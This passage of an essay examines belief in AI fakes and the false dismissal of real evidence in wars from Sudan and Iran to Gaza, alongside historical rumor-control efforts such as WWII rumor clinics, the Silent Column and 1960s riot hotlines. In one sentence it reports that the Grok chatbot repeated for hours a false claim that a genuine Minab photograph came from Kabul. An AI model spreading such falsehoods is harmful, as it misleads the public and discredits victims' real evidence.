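| Most common reason for distrust | The source, 37% of reasons | AI was not used, 35.2% of reasons |

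Most commenters therefore ended up being right both times. Their reasons for distrusting Gould had little to do with how the recording sounded. Only 10.3 percent of the reasons mentioned AI or fabrication, while 37 percent concerned the source. People accused Gould of taking money from the Rapid Support Forces, knowing nothing about Sudan or spreading Israeli propaganda. Another 19.2 percent disputed facts, such as the caption's description of al-Burhan as head of the Muslim Brotherhood, and 15.1 percent expressed support for the army or its commander.

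These percentages are shares of all the reasons given, because one comment could contain up to three reasons. They are consistent with a total of 146 reasons, 15 of them about AI. If so, about 15 of the 87 distrusting commenters wrote that the recording was fabricated.

Some of the other distrusting commenters may have believed the fake. A further 16.4 percent of the reasons, or about 24 comments, came from people who rejected Gould's account of events but did not dispute the recording. One of them defended an order that al-Burhan had apparently never given, arguing that the buildings he mentioned stood near military sites, so it was better for the army to use them before its enemies bombed them. Together with the 10 or so comments that trusted the post, about 34 of the 106 either accepted the recording or left it unchallenged. The 82.1 percent figure measures hostility to the post and greatly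 overstates how many people recognized a fake.

Supporters of the army rejected the post whether or not they thought the voice was real, which fits well with the prediction that people's attitudes determine how they interpret evidence.

The commenters on Ardol's post paid more attention to the recording. About 45 of the 96 distrusting comments argued that AI had not made the recording. They pointed to inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices, which they thought AI could not yet produce. Some had tried out AI tools. Others judged by Ardol's reputation, and one told him that nobody would bother to fake his voice because "you're nothing".

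Not all of the reliance on reputation was prejudice. Someone who hears an implausible accusation from a stranger who gets basic facts about the country wrong has good reason to doubt it, even without listening to the audio. But relying on reputation would also lead people to accept a fake from a source they liked, and neither post tested that. A fair test would need a forgery that favored the commenters' own side, posted by someone they trusted.

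### How much can comments prove?

Two comment sections on one platform are weak evidence of what Sudanese people believed. People who comment on political posts are more vocal and usually more partisan than those who only read them, and X's algorithm determined who saw each post. Mohamed also sampled the most-liked comments, which favored popular opinions and probably left out puzzled questions that nobody liked. This may be why only 2.9 percent of the sampled comments under Ardol's post expressed uncertainty. By contrast, an earlier experiment by Vaccari and Chadwick found that deepfakes left people uncertain more than they misled them.

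A comment also doesn't always reveal whether its writer thinks the recording is real. Someone who writes that the army has their full support may have recognized the fake, believed it or never played it. Mohamed had to guess which, and acknowledges that this is the study's most serious limitation.

The paper also lacks a baseline. Mohamed chose an authentic video as a comparison but reports no results for it. If 80 percent of the comments under genuine footage were also hostile, then 82.1 percent under a fake would be about normal for Sudanese X.

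Many Sudanese also hear about the war through WhatsApp groups, which Beam Reports described to Mohamed as incubators of disinformation, and false claims reach households by word of mouth. People could easily be more likely to believe a recording that a cousin forwards to a family group than one posted publicly, because it comes from someone they trust and there are no comments from strangers calling it a lie.

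### Do better forgeries weaken the prediction?

The surveys in Syracuse, Thailand, the Philippines and Iraq are good evidence that attitudes, exposure and distance affect belief in a spoken or written claim. None of them included a forgery, so they can't show whether those factors matter more than the quality of a fake. The Sudanese study can't show this either, because each post had only one recording and quality didn't vary.

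Crude fakes already convince people who want them to be true, as the picture of the enormous F-35 convinced supporters of Iran's government, so better forgeries would change little for them. Opponents of the government would probably reject the picture however realistic it was, just as al-Burhan's supporters rejected Gould's post.

People with no strong view have no loyalty that inclines them to accept or reject a picture, and those who live far away also lack local knowledge. An obvious mistake, such as a soldier who is too big for the landscape, may be the main thing that stops them from believing a fake. As an invented example, suppose that a crude fake convinces 60 percent of a government's supporters and 10 percent of neutral viewers, while a good one convinces 65 percent and 40 percent. Supporters would still be the most likely to believe, but most of the new believers would be neutral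 viewers. The prediction about attitudes could therefore remain true while forgeries did more harm.

Sound and pictures may also be more convincing than text. Mohamed notes a common worry among researchers that audio and images seem more truthful because they feel familiar and are easy to take in. If that is right, a video gives even a first-time viewer some of the familiarity that a written claim gains only by repetition. Ardol's commenters, however, listened closely, and the details convinced them that the recording was real.

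Their reasoning was sound in July 2023, but it depended on the limits of the tools available then. Better generators learn to imitate overlapping voices and slang that only locals use. Mohamed warns that the low level of deception in the Sudanese comments gives a "misleading sense of safety", because many people rejected the fake for political reasons and would have had little defense against one that fit their politics.

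Living nearby will still protect people against a fake explosion in their own street, however realistic, because they can go and look. It offers much less protection against a fake recording of a private conversation. Someone in Khartoum could not check what al-Burhan had said to his officers any better than someone in London could, and had to rely on what they already thought of him and of the person who posted the recording.

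## Why do people dismiss real evidence as fake?

Ardol claimed that AI had made his recording, but most of the Sudanese commenters who read this claim correctly rejected it. In other recent wars, many people have believed similar claims about genuine photographs. Rejecting authentic evidence as fake or AI-generated is called false dismissal.

The basic law of rumor covers people's acceptance of unconfirmed stories, which good evidence should end. False dismissal is the opposite mistake, and it can begin after good evidence has arrived. Some people refuse to believe a photograph even after investigators confirm it. The relevant older history comes from the atrocity stories of the First World War.

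### The corpse factory

In 1917 British newspapers reported that Germany was boiling down the bodies of its own dead soldiers for fat. The story was false, and in December 1925 the British government accepted Germany's denial. *Falsehood in War-Time* (1928), by the British politician Arthur Ponsonby, collected this and other lies from the war, including the story that German soldiers had cut off a Belgian baby's hands.

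The German army killed more than 6,500 French and Belgian civilians between August and November 1914, according to the historians John Horne and Alan Kramer, whose book is reviewed in Publishers Weekly's *German Atrocities, 1914*. Yet Gullace (2011), in *Allied Propaganda and World War I*, describes a consensus between the wars that Allied propagandists had made the atrocities up. 1914-1918-online's *Othering/Atrocity Propaganda* (2014) explains that the propagandists had mixed real crimes with invented ones, and that exposure of the inventions discredited the reports of real crimes too. This widespread dismissal did not depend on forged photographs.

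Some historians argue that the same suspicion made people doubt early reports that Germany was murdering Europe's Jews. In September 1942 Recha Sternbuch, a Jewish woman in Switzerland, sent a coded cable to the United States with information from escapees. It described mass murder in Poland and said the Nazis were making soap and fertilizer from the corpses. According to War History Online, the American magazine The Christian Century wrote late that year that the parallel with the corpse factory was "too striking to be overlooked". The historian Walter Laqueur thought nobody wanted to be misled twice in one generation.

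A true report of mass murder reached America with a false claim that Germany was making soap from its victims on an industrial scale. Historians have since rejected that claim, which closely resembled a famous hoax.

The evidence that the general public disbelieved the reports is weaker. Gallup (1944), in *Three out of every four Americans think mass murder stories by Germans, are true*, reported that the public's guess at the number of victims was too small. Greene and Newport (2018), in *American Public Opinion and the Holocaust*, report that in November 1944 just under a quarter of those who answered put the number murdered by the Germans in concentration camps at more than a million, and 36 percent put it at 100,000 or fewer. By then, Germany and its collaborators had murdered well over 5 million Jews, though not all in camps.

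Most Americans accepted that the murders were happening but failed to grasp how many there were. Memories of 1917 might explain that, but so might the size of the crime or a shortage of news. The historian Michael Fleming argues that British policymakers and the press knew what Auschwitz was for before the deportations of Hungarian Jews in spring 1944, and that the authorities limited the circulation of what they knew. People who never saw those reports could not have dismissed them as fake. A poll from late 1944 also can't show what the public would have said in 1942, when the reports were new.

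The corpse factory story is a good explanation of why some editors and officials hesitated in 1942, because a few of them gave it as their reason, but it is only one possible explanation of what everyone else believed.

### How known fakes discredit real pictures

Editors who remembered the corpse factory story were reasoning sensibly when they doubted later atrocity stories. If many past stories were false, the next one is more likely to be false too. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how far this reasoning goes when people apply it to pictures.

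Suppose a viewer judges 80 percent of real pictures and 80 percent of fake pictures correctly. The chance that a picture is real, once the viewer has judged it real, is

(0.8 × share of real pictures) ÷ (0.8 × share of real pictures + 0.2 × share of fake pictures).

The prior is the share of pictures that are real, which is also the chance that a picture is real before anyone looks at it closely. The table shows what happens to 100 pictures under two priors.

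| | 10 of 100 are fake | 50 of 100 are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Real pictures judged real | 72 | 40 |
| Fake pictures judged real | 2 | 10 |
| **Chance that a picture judged real is real** | **97%** | **80%** |
| Real pictures judged fake | 18 | 10 |
| Fake pictures judged fake | 8 | 40 |
| **Chance that a picture judged fake is real** | **69%** | **20%** |

The viewer is equally good at telling real pictures from fake ones in both columns. When fakes are rare, a picture that looks real almost certainly is, but when half of all pictures are fake, one in five of those that look real is fake.

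That drop can have a large effect on what people accept. For example, a viewer might believe a picture only when at least 90 percent sure it is real. If 10 of every 100 pictures are fake, this viewer accepts every picture that looks real, including 72 of the 90 real ones. If 50 are fake, no picture meets the viewer's standard, so the viewer rejects all 50 real ones, including any of real bombings, despite being as good as before at telling real pictures from fakes.

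Viewers don't know what share of war pictures are fake, so they guess from the fakes they have heard about. Fact-checkers publish the fakes they find and say much less about the thousands of genuine pictures. If a tenth of war pictures are fake but a viewer thinks half are, the viewer will give an 80 percent chance of being genuine to a picture that has a 97 percent chance on the same evidence.

The bottom row of the table shows that when only a tenth of pictures are fake, more than two thirds of this viewer's accusations of fakery are wrong, because there are so many real pictures to misjudge. Accusations become more reliable as fakes become more common. People who call a picture fake in 2026 are therefore probably right more often than people who did so in 2022, which makes their mistakes more believable too.

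### Graves in Minab and a blanket in Gaza

Iranian authorities put the number of dead at the Minab school at around 170. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that when the families buried them, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated, but investigators then confirmed that it was authentic.

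The accusers had no forensic evidence. Alimardani told the Reuters Institute that people dismissed verified images of the Minab victims with remarks such as "the lighting is too good". Other accusations did not involve AI. EBU Spotlight reports that X's chatbot Grok repeated for hours a claim that a genuine picture of the destruction came from a 2021 attack in Kabul. Some users doubted that so many children would have been at school on a Saturday, which is a normal school day in Iran.

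The prior helps explain why people so quickly disbelieved the photograph of the graves. A sensible viewer bases the prior on how often the source has posted fakes, rather than using one figure for every picture. Iran's government had denied its own abuses for decades, and its embassy in Austria posted the AI-generated picture of a child's backpack at about the same time. Someone who has caught a government posting one fake about Minab has some reason to doubt its next picture of Minab. But opponents of the regime also had a motive to reject the photograph, and these accounts don't show how much of their disbelief came from that motive and how much from this reasoning.

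Alimardani and Rigot write that the burden of proof fell on the families, who had done nothing to cause this doubt.

Saeed Ismail, who had fled his home in northern Gaza at 22, went online to raise money to feed his family. Accounts on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, accused him of being an AI creation because the English words embroidered on his blanket were garbled. No government was involved. He spent hours arguing that he was real.

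Garbled lettering was a common flaw in AI-generated pictures, so the accusers were following a rule that often worked. But a flaw helps to identify fakes only if it is rare in real pictures. Factories that sell blankets in places where few customers read English often treat the words as decoration and don't check the spelling. Anyone who had shopped for a blanket in Gaza would have known this, but the accusers evidently didn't. Silverman found that people near a war were harder to fool with false claims about it, and the same local knowledge would have protected Ismail from a false dismissal.

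A fake that publicizes a true event can also discredit it. In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed protesters, and witnesses took great risks to record it. People in Shiraz sent WITNESS photographs that showed only blood on the pavement, because raising the phone any higher might have given them away. In April, the pro-Israel commentator Eyal Yakoby posted an AI-generated picture of Tehran streets soaked in blood and said it showed these killings. BBC Verify's Sardarizadeh and the British fact-checkers Full Fact identified it as fake. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the fake helped the regime cast doubt on all the records of the killings. They don't cite a case of an official using it that way, but their worry is plausible because there were few real pictures of the killings, so a single famous fake makes up a large share of what most people have seen of them.

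### Real warnings in Tehran

The same doubt is far more dangerous when the evidence is a warning. During the war of June 2025, Israel told residents to leave parts of Tehran before it bombed those areas. Alimardani and Rigot write that Iranians were suspicious of these notices by default. Many trusted neither Israel nor their own government, and AI-generated emergency alerts and faked official messages circulated alongside real ones. By Bayes' rule, each fake alert made the next one less believable, even if it was genuine.

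A resident who thinks a warning has a one in five chance of being real has good reason not to repeat it as news. Staying home for the same reason is harder to justify, because a mistake could be fatal. But leaving was also hard. The notices described areas vaguely or inaccurately, and some arrived in the middle of the night during an internet blackout. Amnesty International called them "sinister and fear-inducing". Some people who stayed may have made a reasonable choice with the information they had.

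The evidence that Iranians also dismissed real casualty reports is less clear. Alimardani and Rigot write that parts of the population assumed the regime was exaggerating or inventing the death toll until they saw the consequences themselves. They cite Alimardani and Gregory's *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (2025), but that article describes state media playing down the damage and urging people not to evacuate.

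The earlier article centers on a man in Sattar Khan, a Tehran neighborhood that Israel had struck on the first day. After the blackout eased on 21 June, he wrote that "Israel has nothing to do with us" and that the clerics were more likely to kill him. Days before, an Israeli strike in the same neighborhood had killed a 23-year-old poet, Parnia Abbasi, and her family. By 25 June the monitoring group HRANA had counted at least 417 civilian deaths nationwide.

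His mistake could have killed him, but it wasn't clearly a false dismissal. He had almost no independent news, and the accounts that reached him came from the Iranian government, which played down the strikes, and the Israeli government, which called them precise. Shibutani would have seen this as an ordinary shortage of news. Neither article includes a survey or names anyone who died after disbelieving a genuine warning, so nobody knows how many people were harmed, though the danger is easy to understand.

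Sometimes even experts could not tell whether evidence was real. On 15 June Iranian state media released a video of a strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. Everyone agreed that Israel had hit the street and killed people there. Some advanced detection tools found signs of generative AI in the video, but BBC Verify and the digital forensics specialist Hany Farid found no conclusive signs of fakery. A Tehran resident who dismissed the video as fake might have been wrong, and would certainly have been wrong to conclude that the strike never happened.

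### When the accused cry fake

In these cases, mostly strangers raised the doubt. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for cases like Ardol's, in which the person embarrassed by the evidence raises the doubt. They expected the dividend to grow as the public learned more about deepfakes, which are AI-generated videos or recordings that imitate real people.

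Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the idea in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing, though in two of the experiments some watched a video of it instead. The researchers then randomly varied whether the politician said nothing or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. The false claims either stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days or accused opponents of a smear.

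Falsely calling a written report misinformation reduced opposition to the politician. In the first experiment, about 44 percent of participants opposed a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34 percent when the politician claimed misinformation. Opposition fell even among supporters of the other party. One experiment also asked whether the politician had made the remark, and belief fell from 44 percent to about 35 percent. The other experiments, which used vaguer questions, mostly found no change in belief, so some participants may have become less opposed to the politician without changing their minds about the facts.

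Politicians who falsely claimed that a video was fake gained no support in three of four comparisons. The exception came in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, when politicians who blamed their opponents gained some support.

In these experiments, politicians who called the story misinformation won slightly more support than those who simply denied it, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Both strategies were already available to politicians in 1942.

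The finding about video is the most likely to be out of date. Participants probably trusted video because they thought it was hard to fake. The share who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 percent to 8 percent between the first experiment and its repeat, and both took place before commercial services could generate a convincing video of an explosion. The scandals in the experiments also concerned tactless remarks by retired politicians. A government that denies bombing a school has more at stake, and its supporters have stronger reasons to believe the denial.

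### Do warnings about fakes make things worse?

If people are more likely to dismiss real evidence when they think fakes are common, warning the public about fakes could lead them to dismiss more of it. The Office of War Information (OWI) similarly feared making Americans too conscious of rumors.

*Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (Twomey, Ching et al., 2023) analyzed 1,231 tweets from January to August 2022, around the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, that mentioned deepfakes together with Ukraine, Zelensky or Putin. Users called real media fake 60 times and correctly identified deepfakes 11 times. They often dismissed a genuine video in which Putin's hand seemed to pass through a microphone, taking the glitch as proof that he was ill, hiding or dead. In 21 tweets, users called the entire war a deepfake.

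On these counts, about 85 percent of the accusations were wrong. The viewer in the earlier example would make the same share of wrong accusations if about 4 percent of pictures were fake, which seems plausible for early 2022. But the counts come from a thematic analysis, not a random sample. The search also required the word "deepfake", so it missed anyone fooled by one, and the researchers excluded tweets in Ukrainian and Russian.

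A warning from Ukraine's government seems to have helped. It had predicted that Russia would release a deepfake of Zelensky surrendering. In March 2022 hackers placed such a video on a Ukrainian news site, and 36 of the tweets treated it as expected. The forgery was also poor, so it might have failed without the warning.

The Ukrainian government published an openly fake video of Putin confessing to war crimes and a computer-generated film of Paris under bombardment. In 15 tweets, people responded by distrusting Ukraine's other material, such as its evidence about the shooting down of Flight MH17. They reasoned that a government able to make such good fakes might have made others, much as Ponsonby's readers reasoned about the Allies.

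Twomey and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training made people better at spotting deepfakes but cut their ability to recognize real media by 9 percent. Whether such training improves accuracy overall depends on how many pictures are fake. Suppose it raises a viewer's success with fakes from 80 to 90 percent and lowers it with real pictures from 80 to 71 percent. If a tenth of pictures are fake, overall accuracy falls from 80 to about 73 percent. If half are fake, it rises slightly, to 80.5 percent. A warning that did more harm than good in 2022 could therefore be worth giving in a war where fakes are much more common. Even then, it would hurt people like the Minab families, because viewers would be more likely to dismiss their real pictures.

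### "It's AI" as a rumor

The claim that a photograph is AI-generated is a rumor when people pass it on without confirmation, and it often resembles the wartime rumors of 1942. It appeals most to people who already dislike whoever the photograph helps.

People even forge evidence that real suffering is fake. After floods in Gaza in November 2026, Facebook users shared a picture of a film crew surrounding children in an artificial pool as proof that the media were staging the suffering. Driver's *AI image attempts to cast doubt on Gaza flooding hardship* found that the picture was AI-generated. An account in Israel had posted it on 14 November with a label saying so. Two days later another post called it "verified as genuine and not AI", so the label had been lost, as it was with the recording of Hemedti. In 2024 somebody used AI to give a third leg to an injured man in a photograph from Al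 Shifa Hospital in Gaza, and people then circulated the altered picture as evidence that pictures of Palestinian victims were fake.

Knapp could have classified false claims that real evidence is fake as wedge or wish rumors. The interwar consensus that reports of German atrocities in Belgium were propaganda shows that people wrongly dismissed real evidence long before AI. In Schiff and colleagues' experiments, plain denials worked about as well as claims of misinformation. For partisans, "it's AI" is mostly a new wording for a denial they would have made anyway.

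Unlike older denials, the claim that a picture looks AI-generated can be made about any picture. Someone who wanted to deny the killings in Belgium had to dispute what had happened in particular towns, but someone can say that a photograph from Minab looks generated without knowing anything about Minab. An investigator may then need days to prove otherwise. Better evidence, the usual cure for rumor, is also less effective here, because a person who thinks that most pictures are fake may find the confirming evidence suspicious too.

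The effect on viewers who have no side seems new. In the worked example, the viewer who wanted to be 90 percent sure stopped believing real pictures only because fakes had become common, not out of prejudice or dishonesty. Such a person might see a picture of the graves in Minab and scroll past it. Horowitz's correspondents would have had nothing to write down, because nobody would have told them a rumor.

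## What limited rumors in earlier wars?

The basic law of rumor suggests two ways to reduce rumor in wartime. Authorities can make the evidence about the fighting less ambiguous or try to stop people talking, but they can't make the fighting less important to people. Newspapers and governments tried both methods during the Second World War. Later, American cities set up telephone lines to answer rumors about riots, and a Canadian nonprofit ran a similar service by text message in Kenya. Many of the people who ran these projects believed they worked, but hardly anyone measured the amount of rumor before and after.

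### Rumor clinics

The Boston Herald's clinic ran as a Sunday column. It printed each rumor in italics, followed by the word FACT and a refutation in bold type, often with a comment on why people found the story appealing. The New England Historical Society reports that copies also appeared on factory bulletin boards, in department store pay envelopes, and with customers' clean laundry.

A man in a saloon was buying drinks because his son had made corporal in Australia. A stranger told him a rumor that hundreds of soldiers sent there were already back in Boston, insane from bad food and terrible living conditions. The bartender wrote this down and sent it to the clinic. He was one of about 300 volunteer listeners, who included waitresses, union representatives and insurance salesmen.

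The clinic's volunteers could sometimes find out where a story had begun. Frances Sweeney heard from an editor at the Herald that Indian soldiers at Fort Devens were killing and raping white people. She traced the story back through his friend, two artists and an official of the seamen's union, who said it had started when a soldier at the fort complained that Indians had no sense of humor. She could do this because each person remembered who had told them.

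When the Herald's column began, The Harvard Crimson reported that the column's main aim was not to disprove every rumor, which was obviously impossible. Allport and Postman later wrote that the clinics seemed to have made the public "rumor conscious" and so given it some immunity. A reader who had seen many refutations would think twice about the next story, even one the Herald had never covered.

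Articles in Reader's Digest and the American Mercury encouraged people to start rumor clinics. Atlas Obscura reports at least a dozen operating at one time, Smithsonian magazine reports that more than 40 newspapers and magazines in the United States and Canada ran them over the whole war, and Behavioral Scientist reports more than 50 new clinics within a year of Boston's. Women's groups, students and university clubs ran some of the clinics, so the counts probably differ partly because they include different kinds of clinics.

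According to Behavioral Scientist, the clinics stayed active until wartime rumors began to fade in 1943, though a newspaper in Reno was still printing a clinic column in August 1944. If rumors did fade, the clinics may have had little to do with it. Knapp had linked the wedge rumors of 1942 to American defeats, and by 1943 the Allies were winning more often.

The only quantitative test of the clinics came from Syracuse, which had its own. Floyd Allport and Lepkin surveyed residents about twelve false rumors and found that regular readers of the rumor column believed them less than other residents did.

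The clinics' supporters had hoped for this result, but readers had chosen to read the column. Opponents of rationing and the New Deal, who according to TIME were especially prone to believe the rumors, may also have avoided a column where they kept reading that the government was behaving well. The invented figures below show how their avoidance could produce the same result even if the column changed no one's mind. They assume that 20 percent of rationing's supporters and 50 percent of its opponents believe a rumor, whether or not they read the column.

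| | Read the column | Did not read it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 supporters of rationing | 60 people, 12 believe | 40 people, 8 believe |
| 100 opponents of rationing | 20 people, 10 believe | 80 people, 40 believe |
| **Share who believe** | **22 of 80, or 28%** | **48 of 120, or 40%** |

Readers may also have learned which answer Allport and Lepkin wanted, since they would recognize a rumor the newspaper had already denied. To rule out these explanations, Allport and Lepkin would have had to deliver the column to randomly chosen households and compare them with the rest.

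The result still helps answer one objection to the clinics. Repetition makes claims more believable, so critics could reasonably fear that a column repeating rumors would spread belief in them. If the column had strongly increased belief among its regular readers, they should have believed more of the rumors than other people did. The comparison doesn't cover people who glanced at the italics and read no further.

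Gordon Allport's own claims about exposing rumors became more modest. In 1954 he doubted that it changed any deeply rooted prejudice. He thought that, at most, it warned mildly prejudiced people that wedge rumors did harm.

### Smothering rumors with news

The OWI thought the clinics' approach was wrong. In its 1943 paper (the Ministry of Information's copy), it advised newspapers and broadcasters to "blanket" rumors with authoritative news without mentioning the rumors themselves. It asked individuals never to repeat a rumor word for word, even to deny it. Someone who knew the facts should state them promptly, and someone who didn't should ask the teller where the story came from.

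The OWI listed seven dangers in fighting rumors. Campaigners could spread the stories they were denying, or print more stories than they effectively refuted. They could make a community too conscious of rumors, create uneasiness that led to more rumors, and make enemy propaganda seem more powerful than it was. If they denied only certain kinds of rumor, the others could circulate more freely. One group could also take over the work and deny only the stories that offended its own members.

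Some of these dangers were real in Boston. The Herald's editors had kept the Queen Mary rumors out of their column. A reader who noticed that the column denied rumors about ration boards but not about the ship might have concluded that the ship had sunk. On the third danger, both sides agreed that the clinics made people more aware of rumor. Allport and Postman counted this as the clinics' main benefit, while the OWI thought that too much awareness was harmful.

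The OWI's strongest objection concerned hate rumors, its name for wedge rumors. Denials appeared to have little effect on them, because when people learned that one story was false, another expressing the same hatred replaced it. The stories about Jews, the draft and black-market meat fit this pattern. But the OWI gave no figures, and its collection recorded only what people said, so it could not show what the same people would have said without a denial. The OWI did think facts could help people who repeated such stories thoughtlessly, without much hatred of their own. Allport reached nearly the same conclusion in 1954.

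The OWI told editors to print a hate rumor only as part of a long list of similar rumors about other groups. In its example, the British, big business, labor, farmers, Catholics, Jews, Baptists and Stalin were all "getting rich on the war". A reader who saw the same accusation against eight targets was supposed to realize that people made it about everybody, and to distrust it in every case.

The idea is clever and might work on someone who had heard only the version about Jews. But it means printing eight rumors to weaken one, which fits poorly with the OWI's rule against repeating any. A reader with a grudge against farmers might also pick out the rumor about them and ignore the others. Nobody seems to have tested the list on readers.

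Critics also doubted the blanket method because general war news does not refute a specific story, such as the one about the factory worker whose head exploded after a perm. The government could not always supply the news, either. When censorship kept a visible warship out of the newspapers, the OWI advised people to say nothing about the ship and to disbelieve sensational stories that had not appeared in the press.

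The OWI had its own reasons to oppose the clinics. According to the New England Historical Society, its officials wanted central control and disliked academics handling government information freely. They set strict conditions for federal money, and in 1943 they told the New York Times that the clinics spread the rumors they tried to stop. The clinics had disappeared by the end of the war. Allport, who had helped set them up, published a study defending his approach. The OWI prevailed through its budget and authority, since neither side had compared the two methods in similar towns. Psychologists later tested whether repeating a false claim to correct it makes people believe it more.

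### Reporting bad news

The OWI and the clinics' organizers agreed that people with honest, complete news would need rumors less. But honest news in 1942 was often bad, and editors worried about its effect on morale and sales.

The Allport brothers studied this question separately, and Time's *The Press* (1943) summarizes their results. In Boston, Gordon Allport and Elizabeth Winship examined 3,226 headlines from a dozen newspapers between mid-August and mid-November 1942, when good news from North Africa balanced bad news from other fronts. In Syracuse, Floyd Allport and Lepkin tested headlines and concluded that reports of Allied losses built morale more than cheerful ones did. Between them, the brothers found that newspapers preferred optimistic headlines, which did not raise sales and made civilians complacent.

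These results supported candor because they removed two excuses for hiding bad news. But the studies measured sales and attitudes to the war effort, not rumors. A family that worked harder after reading about a sunken convoy might still have told the neighbors that the real losses were worse.

The evidence that secrecy fed rumor comes mostly from particular events. President Roosevelt did not describe the losses at Pearl Harbor until a speech more than ten weeks after the attack, and in the meantime people said that the West Coast had no defenses left. Allport and Postman's student survey about that speech is the most direct wartime evidence that an official account could reduce belief in a rumor, though the students had decided for themselves whether to listen.

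The British Ministry of Information's *Daily Report on Morale* (1940) for 16 July said that people in raided areas resented the lack of detailed information, which was "one of the causes of rumour". It also said that many people did not want the government to name the places the Germans had bombed, because they feared for the children who had moved there for safety. Full disclosure, though meant to calm people, would therefore have upset some of them.

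### The Silent Column

A week before that report, the British government had chosen a different remedy. Its early wartime campaigns against careless talk had been fairly gentle and aimed mainly at keeping military secrets from spies. Fox's *Careless Talk* describes a plan to light railway carriages better on long night journeys so that passengers would read instead of talking. The best-known posters, by the cartoonist Fougasse, showed Hitler and Goering eavesdropping on shoppers.

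After the fall of France, British ministers believed that Germany had used rumor as a weapon there, and General Ismay reported that rumor had badly damaged morale during the Dunkirk evacuation. Churchill ordered a stronger campaign against it. On 11 July 1940 Duff Cooper, the Minister of Information, broadcast to the nation, and advertisements the next day urged people to join the "Silent Column" by keeping rumors to themselves and making others do the same. One advertisement introduced types of dangerous neighbor, including Mr. Glumpot, Miss Leaky Mouth and Miss Teacup Whisper. The campaign advised anyone who overheard careless talk to start writing it down on an old envelope.

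At the same time, courts were punishing people for defeatist talk under wartime regulations. Police in South Yorkshire charged a councillor who had apparently criticized the former prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, for leaving the country unprepared. The Manchester Guardian reported that officers had searched the home of a respectable Labour Party member and taken away a book on agricultural policy. Informants told the ministry's regional staff, "It's the Gestapo over here", and some said they were afraid to open their mouths.

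Churchill dropped the campaign on 23 July, less than two weeks after the first advertisements. According to Hansard (1940), the official record of Parliament, he said it was well meant but seemed to suggest that loyal people should not discuss the war. He promised a review of every sentence passed for loose or defeatist talk but refused to withdraw the regulation. On 1 August, the government's spokesman in the House of Lords admitted that the campaign "certainly did not have the desired effect" (Hansard, 1940).

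The prosecutions seem to have done more damage than the advertisements. In late July, the Ministry of Information found that fewer than 10 percent of workers in one large aircraft factory and fewer than 5 percent of people in one village had heard of the Silent Column. The prosecutions, however, were a general topic of conversation. The ministry had looked at only two places and had an interest in showing that the press had exaggerated the outcry, but its regional reports support the finding about the prosecutions.

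The one hint that rumor fell comes from the Ministry of Information's office in Newcastle, which reported "Rumours largely diminished" in July and added that people were worried by the growing number of prosecutions. The office noted that this came during a lull in the fighting, so people may have had less to talk about. Frightened people might also have stopped telling rumors to anyone who could report them, including the ministry's own informants.

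The basic law gives little reason to expect that silence would work, because silence does not make the evidence clearer. Someone who hears nothing from the neighbors and little from the government is more uncertain than before. Another Ministry of Information report that month said the public did not need to be urged to be cheerful or calm, but did need explanation.

The ministry went back to humor and reissued Fougasse's posters, which people liked, though their popularity was weak evidence that they worked. The research organization Mass-Observation found that people were amused by another joke slogan, "Be like Dad, Keep Mum", but did not take it seriously. In January 1941 it reported that campaigns against rumor mainly affected an acutely nervous minority and did little to make others act. Prosecutions continued on a small scale. In the first nine months of 1943, courts found 54 people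 guilty of careless talk, fined 34 of them, imprisoned 13 and put seven on probation.

Some American officials also combined calls for silence with corrections. The Oregon Secretary of State's *We Are Being Invaded With Lies and Propaganda* describes a state rumor division that asked citizens not to repeat a story "to a soul" and to report it at once. The division promised to investigate, publish the facts and pass relevant information to the FBI, so reporting a neighbor's story could lead federal agents to contact the neighbor.

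### Rumor control centers

In the late 1960s, American cities brought back the idea of a place where people could have a rumor checked. A presidential commission on the riots of 1967 had concluded that rumors could prolong and worsen riots but did not start them. At least 97 cities opened telephone lines, according to the sociologist Terry Ann Knopf's count in CityLab (2015). A caller repeated a story to an operator, who checked it with police or other officials and reported back.

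Chicago's rumor center, Rumor Central, handled 40,000 calls in five days during the riots that followed the murder of Martin Luther King Jr. in April 1968. Time's *Rampage & Restraint* says that most were about fantasies, such as the lynching of two nuns or the Black Power leader Stokely Carmichael landing from a submarine on Lake Michigan. The center had 47 staff and 35 volunteers, so each would have had to answer nearly a hundred calls a day even if all of them worked every day.

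The magazine thought that Chicago's toll of 11 deaths and 911 injuries might have been far higher without Rumor Central, but it did not compare Chicago with a similar city that had no center. The claim is also doubtful because the centers, according to CityLab, mainly served white people in the suburbs, far from the trouble. Black residents relied on family and neighbors, and often did not trust the authorities who ran the lines. Correcting rumors for frightened suburban families was worthwhile, but those families were unlikely to be in the streets that night.

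Detroit kept unusually good records, which Pimentel (2020) used in *Det(riot)ers* to follow the center from its opening in March 1968. The figures below show how quickly demand for it rose and fell.

| Period | Calls |
|---|---|
| 13–19 March 1968 | 118 a day |
| 7 April 1968, three days after King's murder | 1,399 in one day |
| 14–30 April 1968 | 21 a day |
| 6 June 1968, the day Robert Kennedy died | 69 in one day |
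| August–December 1968 | 1.3 a day |
| 1969 | 2.2 a day |

The city hoped the calls would help predict riots, but they were poor predictors because the large increases came after something had happened. In quiet weeks, callers mostly reported vague fears, such as a story that Black militants were planning to kill white children. Operators could tell callers whether there was a curfew, but they had no fact that would settle a fear like that.

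The pattern of calls fits the basic law, since people wanted information when an event was important and unclear and stopped asking when the city was calm. But call records can't show whether an answer ended a rumor or whether the caller kept repeating it. We also don't know why calls dwindled. Residents might have stopped hearing rumors, lost interest in the service or found that the radio was quicker.

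In 1968, activists Celes King III and Luther Fuller tried to solve the problem of trust in Los Angeles by founding a center that was independent of the city and run by and for Black residents. Its volunteers went to crime scenes and protests to see for themselves. King considered the center very effective, and said it closed in 1973 because Black journalists were getting more jobs and the government had set up community-relations offices. King was a founder, though, and no one seems to have measured the results. The center did at least reach people whom the official lines did not.

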